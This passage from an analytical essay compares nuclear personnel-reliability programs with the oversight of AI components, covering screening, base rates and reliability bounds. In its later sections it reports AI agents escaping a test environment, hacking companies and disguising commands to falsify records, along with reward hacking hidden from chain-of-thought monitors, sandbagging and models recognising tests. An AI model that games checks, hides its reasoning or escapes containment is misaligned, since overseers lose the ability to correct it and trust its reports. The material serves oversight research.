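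The figures do not show how many of the original decisions were wrong. GAO notes that some of the excluded guards may have had medical problems that later healed. The program had also dropped some of its old grounds for exclusion, such as degraded job performance after hypnosis. GAO does not say how many cases fell into either group. The share of original decisions that the reviewers disagreed with could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all of the 2,628 had recovered or benefited from a rule change, to 83 percent, if none had.

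Exclusion from the PRP also had more serious consequences in 2016. Previously, an excluded guard could still work at a base without nuclear weapons, but now exclusion would end a career as a guard, at a time when the Air Force was having trouble filling its nuclear guard posts. Reviewers may have been more lenient as a result. They also looked only at people the program had excluded, so they could not check whether commanders had certified other guards by mistake.

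On re-review, the Air Force judged that most of these exclusions did not reflect a permanent problem, but many guards had been barred from nuclear posts until then. A program that removes people or AI components probably needs to review its removals regularly.

Air Force officials told GAO that commanders outside the nuclear field often did the first review of people moving into nuclear jobs, and that because these commanders lacked experience, they tended to apply the standards too strictly or too loosely. The Air Force has since given much of this work to a central office whose staff know the standards. The officials' account is the nearest evidence on consistency, since GAO reports no direct test in which two commanders separately judged the same files under the same rules to see how often they disagreed.

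### Removals that did not take effect

The Energy Department, which builds and transports nuclear weapons, has a similar system called the Human Reliability Program. The department's inspector general has examined what happens after an official decides to remove someone from the program.

In the most serious case, on July 14, 2011, a member of the Office of Secure Transportation, whose agents escort nuclear weapons on the road, joined a mission while suspended from the program and not qualified with weapons. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Management of Certain Aspects of the Human Reliability Program and Incident Reporting* (2015), he got into a facility he had no authority to enter and signed a receipt for the material there. The published report is heavily redacted, but E&E News' *Suspended agent had ‘unauthorized access’ to nukes* identifies the place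 as a nuclear weapons storage area. Officials said he always had an escort and never took physical possession of anything.

The inspector general mainly blamed the agent, who had disobeyed an order to avoid duties that required certification. But some officials had known of his suspension before the mission, and one had asked a colleague to keep him off it. The colleague did not step in, believing the agent would avoid restricted duties. The operations center could not see which agents were suspended. A formal inquiry began only on July 20, and the inspector general could not establish who had reported what before then. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General (2014) had withdrawn an earlier version of this report after the agency responsible for the transport office questioned its accuracy, but the reissued version still found no cover-up.

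The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017) found a similar gap at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where certified guards protect uranium. Two people had kept working for up to six days after the responsible official decided to remove them, because the signed letters were slow to reach the contractor who sent out the notices restricting access. Staff now carry the letters by hand. None of the organizations involved had a complete list of the people removed, and individual files sometimes omitted removals or the reasons for them.

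The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Procurement Administration and Human Reliability Program Revocations* (2016) confirmed that no overall deadline applied to reinstating a suspended transport agent or revoking the agent's certification. Agents stayed on paid leave until the final decision, which could take years. The regulation set 30-day limits for a few stages but none for much of the process, and officials had been trying to rewrite it since about 2007. The transport office argued that incidents differ too much for a fixed timetable. That is a fair reason to allow extensions, but a deadline with extensions, like the Defense Department's one-year limit on suspensions, would still force someone to look at the case.

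The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General returned to the program in August 2024 with an audit of the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The report, *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024), is closed to the public because it contains sensitive nuclear information, but its recommendations are on the office's web page for the audit. They concern gaps in access controls and call for monthly reviews of the logs that record exceptions in accounting for personnel. This suggests that keeping track of where people were was still a problem, though the public cannot judge how serious it was.

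An AI component could be easier to suspend than a person, because an operator might cut off its data and network access within seconds. That works only if someone has an up-to-date list of everywhere the component is running, the kind of record Oak Ridge did not have for a guard force. The list must include backup systems and copies inside other software.

### Whether the reforms worked

When GAO asked in 2017 whether the new standard for guards had been effective, Air Force officials said they had not yet reviewed the question. They were collecting data for a broader assessment of the nuclear forces.

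By May 2021 the Defense Department had closed 165 of the 247 actions it had drawn from the 2014 reviews, which covered far more than the PRP. GAO questioned how officials knew the actions had worked. For many of them, including many that affected the guard force, a key measure was the trend in surveys of morale and working climate. GAO judged the surveys unreliable for this purpose because of data-entry errors, missing data and low response rates. The officials tracking the reforms had not reconsidered whether to use the surveys.

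In a parallel effort on nuclear command and control systems, officials proposed closing four recommendations because the department had set up processes to keep working on them. They told GAO that closing the recommendations did not mean all the underlying problems had been solved.

No published study seems to estimate how many dangerous people the PRP has stopped. Such an estimate would be hard to make because when a commander removes an officer, nobody learns whether that officer would have sabotaged a missile. Serious incidents are also so rare that several years without one are only weak evidence that the program works. The services could still measure some things, such as how often two commanders agree on a case, or how much drug use random tests find that supervisors had missed.

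### What auditors could check in an AI component

An auditor of an AI warning component could inspect the paperwork to confirm that the installed version matches the certified one, that an official signed the test report, and that operators completed their training. These checks are worth making because an unrecorded change to the software could invalidate the earlier tests. But a component could pass all of them and still miss a type of missile launch that was absent from its training data.

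The PRP's history also suggests that if an audit could ground the whole system over a small error in the records, the people responsible for the component would add rules of their own to avoid it. They might take the component out of service after every harmless software warning, as Air Force units suspended people for dental appointments. Operators would then have to work without it more often, and might start to ignore the warnings.

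Nobody could ethically plant a dangerous officer in a missile crew to find out whether the squadron commander would notice. Engineers, however, can deliberately damage a copy of the component, for example by training it on wrongly labeled images, and run it in a test setting to see whether the monitoring system detects the fault. Repeating this with many different faults gives an estimate of *d*, the share of faulty components that monitoring detects. Running sound copies through the same process gives an estimate of *f*, the share of sound components wrongly flagged.

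The estimate of *d* would apply only to faults like those the engineers planted. The monitoring system might catch 95 percent of those faults and none of the ones nobody imagined. Auditors could reduce this problem by having a separate team design the faults and keep them secret from the people who run the monitoring.

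## Why people and models hide their own faults

Audits and planted faults miss some problems, so the PRP also relies on people to report themselves and one another. An officer who has started drinking too much usually knows it long before her commander does, and her crew partner may know it too. But if either of them reports it, she can lose her nuclear duty, along with pay and standing in the squadron.

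Suppose Lieutenant Reyes, the fictional missile officer, is sleeping badly and suspects she is depressed. If she tells the medical staff, her commander may suspend her, and colleagues will have to cover her shifts. If she keeps quiet, she may recover before anyone notices. Let *R* be what reporting would cost her, *C* what she would suffer if someone found out she had hidden the problem, and *p* the chance of that happening. If she considers only her own interests, she reports when:

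*R* < *p* × *C*

If a hidden problem has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, fear of getting caught is reason enough to report only when getting caught is more than ten times as bad as reporting. Many people report anyway, because they take the duty seriously or want treatment. This comparison leaves out those motives, but it is useful because a program can change each part of it, by looking harder for problems, punishing concealment more, or making the consequences of reporting less severe. Harsher punishment has a drawback, because someone who has already hidden a problem for a month then has more reason to keep hiding it.

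### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

In 2015 and 2016, airmen who guarded nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming bought, shared and used LSD. The drug ring went undetected for months, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Los Angeles Times (2018). The Air Force disciplined 14 airmen, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. Nobody accused them of using drugs on duty.

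Investigators got a key lead in March 2016, when one of the airmen posted drug-related material on social media. At a gathering in a Cheyenne apartment in late 2015, which someone recorded on video, the alleged ringleader had set rules for using LSD. The first was "No social media at all," Fox News reported.

Drug testing did not expose the ring. The Pentagon had stopped screening for LSD, according to WBOI's *Air Force Uncovered LSD Use Among Airmen Guarding Nuclear Missiles* (2018). But the airmen also took ecstasy, cocaine and marijuana, which military tests do look for. Some of these drugs leave the body within days, so a user can easily pass an occasional test.

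Peer reporting did not expose it either. Any of the airmen at the apartment could have gone to a supervisor, but they would have had to explain what they were doing there. Peer reports work best when only one person has a problem, because when a whole group shares it, everyone who knows about it has the same reason to keep quiet.

### What pilots hide, and what they report

Researchers seem to have studied the fear of reporting one's own problems more in pilots than in missile crews. The jobs are similar in this respect because a pilot who admits to a medical problem may lose the certificate needed to fly.

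*Mental health of airline pilots in France* describes an anonymous online survey of 1,220 pilots. Of these, 28.3 percent did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms, for fear of losing their certificate. 54 percent would be willing to report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed that their careers would not suffer. Protecting careers would therefore probably help, but some of the remaining pilots may have been worried about privacy or stigma. About 40 percent of the pilots' scores indicated alcohol misuse, which few of them would be likely to volunteer to an examiner. The pilots chose whether to take part, so these percentages may not hold for the whole profession.

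Hoffman and colleagues found that military pilots often acknowledged avoiding health care because they feared losing flying status, according to *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, a 2026 review. Another review, *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, reports that 1.9 to 12.6 percent of pilots have major depression, about the same as in the general population, but that disclosure is disproportionately low. It also reports that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. If missile crews are similar, an officer's crew partner may notice a problem that the officer sincerely denies.

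American pilots have a much safer way to report their own flying mistakes. They can send a confidential account to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that licenses them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, though it can still find that a violation took place. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

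The PRP can copy only part of this design. NASA can do without names because it collects reports to help the industry learn about hazards, but a commander who has to keep an impaired officer off tonight's shift needs to know who she is. The PRP can still limit the consequences of reporting. It already lets a medical authority recommend a suspension after a sexual assault without revealing the assault to the commander. For other problems, reporting is probably safe enough if the resulting absence is short, predictable, and leaves no lasting mark on the person's record.

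The reforms of the last decade partly achieved this. The Defense Department dropped automatic temporary decertification, so Reyes's commander can now look into her sleep problem before deciding whether to take her off duty. The main evidence that this has made people more open is still the impression of officials at one Air Force wing. A program can also make reporting too attractive, as it did for the people who reported stress to avoid unpleasant shifts.

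### Operators and vendors

An organization that builds or operates an AI component faces a choice like Reyes's. A vendor that reports a fault in a warning system may lose the contract, and a military unit that reports one may lose a tool it depends on.

AI companies have already faced such choices. In May 2026, Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during a security test by the firm Irregular. Google kept this quiet for months, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026), and the Wall Street Journal was the first to report it. Sabin noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that by September Google was one of the few AI developers that had not disclosed a security lapse.

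In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Hochberg, 2026, *Fixed or just hidden?*). OpenAI recognized the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It then published a technical report and cooperated with an outside investigation. The company was apparently slower to disclose another incident, in which its agents took over a German wiki forum and used it as a message board. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks when the press revealed it.

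Two states have passed laws requiring AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will give large developers 72 hours. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

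For a company just above the revenue threshold, that fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Being open about an incident can cost far more. After the July incident, OpenAI paused training and postponed its largest planned training run, at a cost it called significant. A fine this small gives a company little reason to report an incident, although the risk of damage to its reputation if a concealed incident came out might give it a stronger reason.

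Hochberg also points out that existing reporting duties cover defined classes of serious incidents and may leave out near misses. He proposes that developers report near misses to an independent body. They would disclose how long the failure took to detect, what they did about it, and whether an independent monitor confirmed that the fix had worked.

A military component would probably need its own rules, because the state laws target large developers of general-purpose models. Vendors would have more reason to report candidly to the repository proposed in the Senate committee's 2027 draft if the office receiving the reports did not also award the contracts. A hacked company and a newspaper made the July and May incidents public, but few outsiders could notice a fault in a classified warning system.

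### When training penalizes what a model writes

A language model can also supply evidence about its own faults. Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers search this reasoning for signs of misbehavior, usually with a second model as the monitor.

The misbehavior often comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. A model can learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can write code that passes the tests but does not work. If the model writes "I'll just make the tests pass" in its reasoning, a monitor can catch the hack.

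In a small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, hacking-related language stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

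The 61 percent figure measures words, and the number of hacks the model openly mentioned may have fallen much less. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the number grew in line with the suspicious features, to 126. Openly mentioned hacks would then have fallen from 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from 11 to 46. A developer who looked only at the vocabulary would have thought the problem was more than half solved. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

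Other companies have made the same mistake with less obvious damage. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reported that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic exposed about 8 percent of its Mythos model's reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reported that the error went unnoticed for a long time and affected two other models.

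The amount of pressure may explain the different results. In *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, researchers deliberately built a reasoning monitor into the training reward. A little of this training made the model more capable and better behaved. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intentions.

### A model of when concealment pays

Hochberg uses a simple mathematical model to work out when a penalty will produce hidden cheating. An AI agent works on a series of tasks, some of which are impossible. It earns a reward of 1 for solving a task or cheating undetected, and nothing if a monitor detects the cheating. Cheating takes effort *k*, and hiding it takes additional effort *c*. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and hidden cheating with a lower probability *d*ₖ.

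The example column below uses invented values: *d*ₒ = 0.9, *d*ₖ = 0.4, and 0.05 for each of the two costs.

| What the agent does on an impossible task | Expected payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats openly | 1 − *d*ₒ − *k* | 0.05 |
| Cheats and hides it | 1 − *d*ₖ − *c* − *k* | 0.50 |
| Gives up | 0 | 0 |
| Reports that the task is impossible, for a reward *r* | *r* | 1, if *r* = 1 |

Hidden cheating is worth more than open cheating whenever *d*ₒ − *d*ₖ is greater than *c*. The penalty then stops cheating on impossible tasks only if hidden cheating is worth less than giving up, which requires *d*ₖ to be greater than 1 − *c* − *k*. In the example, the monitor would have to catch more than 90 percent of hidden cheating, but it catches 40 percent.

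The penalty works better on tasks the agent is confident it can solve, because honest work brings a higher expected reward there. Developers can also remove the reward for cheating, for instance by repairing a faulty test, so that the agent gains nothing by hiding. But they can repair only the flaws they know about.

Rewarding reports is the other remedy, and it has the same weakness as lenient suspensions. An agent that gets full reward for calling a task impossible will do so for tasks it could have solved. Hochberg proposes checking a share of the reports and giving no reward for false ones. Suppose full reward is 1, the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a task is impossible, and the effort of honest work subtracts 0.1 if the task can be solved. Honest work is then worth 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. An unchecked report is worth 1, so the agent reports the task as impossible. If the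 developer checks half of all reports, a report is worth only 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.6, so the agent does better by working honestly.

Timing also mattered when Hochberg simulated a single neural network that handled every kind of task. When he introduced the penalty and the reward for reports together, reports often failed to replace hidden cheating by the end of training. Rewarding reports from the start, before introducing the penalty, prevented this in nearly all runs.

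Nobody has tested these conditions on the training of real language models, and Hochberg's own analysis of published data gives some reason to doubt that penalties usually backfire. He looked at coding models trained with penalties from a probe, a tool that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. The model's pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above its pass rate on the full set of tests in 21 of 29 runs without a penalty, but in only 13 of 90 runs with the strongest penalty. A strong penalty can apparently improve behavior, at least when other parts of the training also make it harder for the model to learn to evade the probe.

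### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried rewarding disclosure separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that adds a "confession" after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it keeps both rewards.

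Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. The 4.4 percent is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 20 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its misbehavior.

OpenAI also trained the model to write sentences of specified lengths, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after its sentences. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure.

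Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model may cheat on a task and still confess honestly, because telling the truth is easy. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a coding problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is the better strategy for the main answer. In the confession, the model only has to point to what it did, which a judge can easily check. Even if a lie would fool the judge half the time, honesty scores better as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time.

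A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, accepts this for today's models but doubts that it will hold for long. An admission of fault is easy to check, but checking a model's claim that nothing is wrong is as hard as checking its original answer. A model capable enough to predict which lies would go undetected might do better by lying.

OpenAI's tests do not settle this, because they gave the model little reason to lie in its confessions. Even before the training, it confessed fairly well, and OpenAI's researchers found no cases in which it had deliberately left something out, so the improvement may have come mostly from more thorough reports. Results got worse on one test, in which the model was told that OpenAI would not deploy it if it scored above 50 percent. This gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the missed cases,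 the trained model admitted to giving wrong answers but not to the motive, which would matter most to a security officer.

Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested models that lie when questioned. They trained models to admit factual errors, then asked them about hidden objectives. The answers identified the models with hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Without this training, the model lied and the score was 0. But Chaurasia, Tan and Li (2026) found that models trained this way make more factual mistakes.

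*Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids that kind of side effect by training a small set of additional parameters to act as a separate persona that reports honestly. Researchers switch these parameters off while the model does its normal work, so training them cannot change how the model does its job.

### Fear and training signals

Punishing disclosure can suppress it in both people and models, but the remedies differ. Reyes thinks about what will happen to her, so a promise of leniency could change her behavior the next day if she believed it. The model in Google's run did not need to anticipate anything, because training made reasoning without the telltale words more likely when it scored better. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models have trouble controlling their written reasoning on purpose. Promising leniency to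 such a model would achieve little unless the developer also changed the training.

The distinction is already less clear in more capable systems. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would audit their transcripts, and discussed how to falsify the record. They disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts investigators examined, though OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. This behavior looks more like a person hiding evidence before an inspection. Cheng also reports that Gemini models control their reasoning better than OpenAI's do.

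A separate reward for confession removes the penalty for honesty during training. It does not help when a model fails to recognize its own faults, which was the cause of most missed confessions in OpenAI's tests. Barak and colleagues add that a model may be honest only in answering the questions its developers thought to ask. An image classifier that labels heat sources as launches cannot confess, so engineers would have to detect its faults in other ways.

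Buyers can also bring back the penalty for admitting faults. Suppose a vendor offers five versions of a language-model component and the military chooses the one that reports the fewest faults. That version may be the best of the five or the one that hides the most. Hochberg treats choosing which version to release as its own form of selection, so a separate reward during training would not protect against this. The military could instead compare the versions on faults that independent testers find, and give credit for those a version had already reported.

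## The anthrax case and the limits of predicting rare insiders

People who plan to steal a weapon or spy for a foreign power will not report themselves, so a program has to find them through records, interviews and tests. In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI eventually held Bruce Ivins responsible. He was an insider, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

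Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so the case never went to trial. Scientists have disputed part of the evidence. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the FBI's biological, physical and chemical work, including its analysis of a flask of spores from Ivins's laboratory. In 2011 its committee concluded that this work alone could not establish where the mailed spores came from. The committee did not examine the behavioral evidence.

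### What Ivins's records contained

In 2009, at the Justice Department's request, a federal judge authorized a panel of outside experts to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. The nine members of the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two American Red Cross officials, according to CBS News. The records went back to 1978, two years before Fort Detrick hired him.

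The panel published its findings in March 2011. Ivins had a diagnosable mental illness and a long obsession with a sorority, and he had told mental health professionals about break-ins he had committed. Good Morning America reported that the panel thought he had sent the letters for revenge and to redeem himself after questions about his vaccine work. The panel also found that his disqualifying behavior was in his medical record, and that personnel at work could have learned of it "had it been pursued." More broadly, it concluded that the Army could have anticipated and prevented the attacks (KUNC, 2011).

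The panel made 14 recommendations, including that employers examine medical records more thoroughly and that nobody receive a security clearance without agreeing to release them (The Washington Times, 2011). The PRP already has similar rules, so its medical staff might well have found what Ivins's employers missed, although they might not learn about visits to a private therapist.

The panel made a strong case that Ivins should not have worked with anthrax, which holds whether or not he sent the letters. Its claim that the Army could have prevented the attacks is weaker, because it depends on his guilt. The panel's chairman, the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff, had consulted for the FBI on the investigation. The panel also read one man's file already knowing what the FBI accused him of. To know whether such a file predicts an attack, the panel would have had to count the scientists with equally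 troubling records who never harmed anyone.

None of the panel's members believed that a profile of a bioterrorist exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012). One of the psychiatrists was struck by Ivins's ability to wall off parts of his life, which suggests that his colleagues might have noticed little even if they had been watching for trouble.

John Walker spied for the Soviet Union while in the PRP, apparently mainly for money. His ring lasted about 17 years, continuing long after he retired from the Navy in 1976. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after his former wife reported him.

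The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) noted that people in a number of major American espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening, so it also considered how to monitor employees afterwards. But these cases cannot show how well screening works. Anyone screened out never had the access needed to become an insider, so almost all known insiders are people who passed.

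### The biosecurity board's review

The anthrax letters led the government to ask whether every laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens should have a program like the PRP. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee, called a national program "unnecessary at this time" in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), published two years before the panel reported on Ivins.

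Anyone who wanted unescorted access to the most dangerous pathogens already had to pass a check of federal databases for crimes, terrorist links and a few other disqualifying grounds. The mental health ground covered only people whom an official body had judged mentally incompetent or dangerous, or had committed to an institution, so years of outpatient therapy would not have disqualified anyone.

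The board first listed the traits it wanted in a laboratory worker. Some were matters of record, such as having no felony convictions. Others were emotional stability, sound judgment, a positive attitude toward safety rules, and freedom from anything that might expose them to coercion. The board then looked for ways to measure these traits and found that some were extremely hard to assess objectively. It was also unclear whether they predicted who would become a threat.

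Psychological tests often detect major mental illness, but the board thought they were less useful for subtler problems. It also thought that detecting malicious intent was extremely difficult, if not impossible. It called credit checks "essentially meaningless" for this purpose, because laboratory staff range from graduate students to tenured professors and their finances vary accordingly. It worried that a burdensome program would drive good researchers into other fields, or isolate those who stayed and so make an insider attack more likely.

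Some of the board's reasons do not apply to nuclear weapons. Most dangerous pathogens occur in nature, and a thief can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, so guarding laboratories removes only part of the risk. Universities also have little experience with security clearances. But the board's doubts about the evidence apply to the PRP, which uses the same kinds of assessments that the board was judging.

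The board was less demanding about evidence for the measures it preferred. It favored engaged leadership, meaning managers who value security and encourage teamwork and vigilance, mainly because many people it consulted recommended it. Fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed the federal database check, and the board took this as a sign that laboratories were already screening people well. The figure could equally mean that few unsuitable people applied, or that the check missed them. No one had briefed the board on the personnel side of the anthrax investigation, so it could not consider what was in Ivins's file.

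### Predictive validity and base rates

The board could not find evidence of predictive validity, which is how well a test result forecasts a later outcome. To measure it for insider threats, researchers would have to test a large group, leave everyone in place regardless of the results, and wait to see who turned out to be dangerous. No commander would leave people who failed the test near nuclear weapons. The study would also produce few cases to analyze. If one person in 10,000 becomes a dangerous insider, a study of 100,000 people would yield about ten.

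Even an accurate test would have trouble with a condition this rare. Suppose that a force of 10,000 includes one dangerous person, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. On average it flags 0.8 dangerous people and 0.05 × 9,999, or about 500, sound ones. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is therefore:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 500) ≈ 1 in 626

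This result depends mostly on the base rate, here one in 10,000. For half of the people flagged to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 12,500 sound people.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) made a similar calculation for the Energy Department, which was using polygraphs to screen staff at its nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The Council imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees and compared a sensitive setting with one that flags fewer people.

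| Test | Dangerous people in 10,000 | Dangerous people flagged | Sound people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test above | 1 | 0.8 on average | 500 | 1 in 626 |
| Polygraph, sensitive setting | 10 | 8 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Polygraph, cautious setting | 10 | 2 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a screening test when almost everyone is trustworthy. The cautious setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. An examiner who passed everybody without a test would be right 99.9 percent of the time and miss all ten.

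These figures assume a more accurate polygraph than the research supports. The Council relied on 57 studies in which examiners questioned people about specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Screening involves vaguer questions, such as whether an employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and honest people may not be sure of the answer. A trained spy may also be able to control the responses the machine measures. The Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. The Energy Department later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

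### What screening can still do

Screening may work without catching anyone. A spy who expects a polygraph may never apply for the job, and an employee may confess to a security violation before or during the test. The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs probably help in these ways. But the benefit depends on people believing that the test works, and if officials believe it too, they may neglect other precautions.

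Most of the problems the PRP looks for are also far more common than espionage. Abrams reports alcohol dependence in 7 percent of military personnel. Suppose the invented test above detected alcohol dependence with the same accuracy. Among 10,000 people, it would flag 560 of the 700 who were dependent and wrongly flag 465 others, so more than half of the flags would be right. A test that is too inaccurate to pick out spies can therefore still find many people who are unfit for duty, some of whom will then get treatment.

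The harm from false positives depends on what happens after a flag. Checking each of the 500 sound people for an hour would take 500 hours. If the commander instead suspended each of them for a week, the force would lose almost ten years of work and might be as short of staff as the units that suspended people for dental appointments.

A second test can also narrow the list. If it has the same accuracy and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 25 sound people will fail both, and about one in 40 of those who fail both will be dangerous. Requiring two failures also lowers the chance of catching the dangerous person from 80 percent to 64 percent. Doctors often screen patients this way, but their second test is usually more accurate than the first, and the Council knew of no such test to follow the polygraph. It advised agencies to use a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate,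 never as grounds for action against an employee.

### The rule of three

Engineers can sometimes measure how often an AI component fails by running it on a very large number of inputs, whereas a personnel program has to predict whether a person will fail. If the component never fails in testing, its true failure rate may still be above zero, but engineers can calculate how high it might plausibly be.

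Let *p* be the chance that the component fails on any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record is the one at which such a record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

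*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a component completes *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the trials would have had at least a 95 percent chance of exposing a failure. To support a claim that a component fails less than once in a million trials, engineers therefore need about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one trial fails.

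The number of trials needed depends on the confidence level required. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter formula that allows for error in both directions. At 99 percent confidence, it gives a bound of about 5.3/*n*, so the same one-in-a-million claim would take about 5.3 million trials.

If each ran one trial per second, 100 copies of a piece of software would finish three million trials in a little over eight hours, and engineers can reset each copy to the same starting state before every trial. A missile officer who completed eight exercises a day, 250 days a year, would need 1,500 years. She would also learn, get tired and remember earlier exercises, so the trials would not all measure the same thing.

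A false-alarm rate of one in a million may still be too high. A warning component that examined one image per second would process about 31.5 million images a year and raise about 32 false alarms. Engineers would need roughly 950 million trials to support a claim of less than one false alarm per decade.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) both argue that testing cannot confirm some claims of reliability. Aircraft designers, for example, aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, confirming this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years for 10,000 copies of a system running day and night. Numerical safety limits, which the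 United States also sets for its nuclear warheads, therefore have to rest partly on other evidence, such as an analysis of the design.

### When the bound does not hold

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) sets out what the rule of three requires. The test inputs must be independent draws from the conditions the software will meet in service. The software and its settings must stay the same, and whoever judges the results must recognize a failure.

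Engineers could probably meet these conditions when testing a component that detects missile launches for false alarms, because satellites produce ordinary images all the time. To test for missed attacks, they have only test launches and simulated images, so the bound would apply only to those.

Even real images can easily fail to be independent. A sensor that takes ten images a second produces three million in three and a half days. Those images share the same season and much of the same weather, so a perfect score on all of them provides little evidence about performance during the rest of the year.

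An adversary can make the bound irrelevant. Suppose a pattern of heat sources makes the component miss a launch, and the pattern occurs by chance once in ten million images. A three-million-image test would probably not include it. An adversary who discovered the pattern could produce it deliberately, and every copy of the component would fail at once. A force of 10,000 people is safer in this respect, since no single trick is likely to work on all of them.

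Language models can also tell tests from real use. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a perfect score on millions of trials may not carry over to real use.

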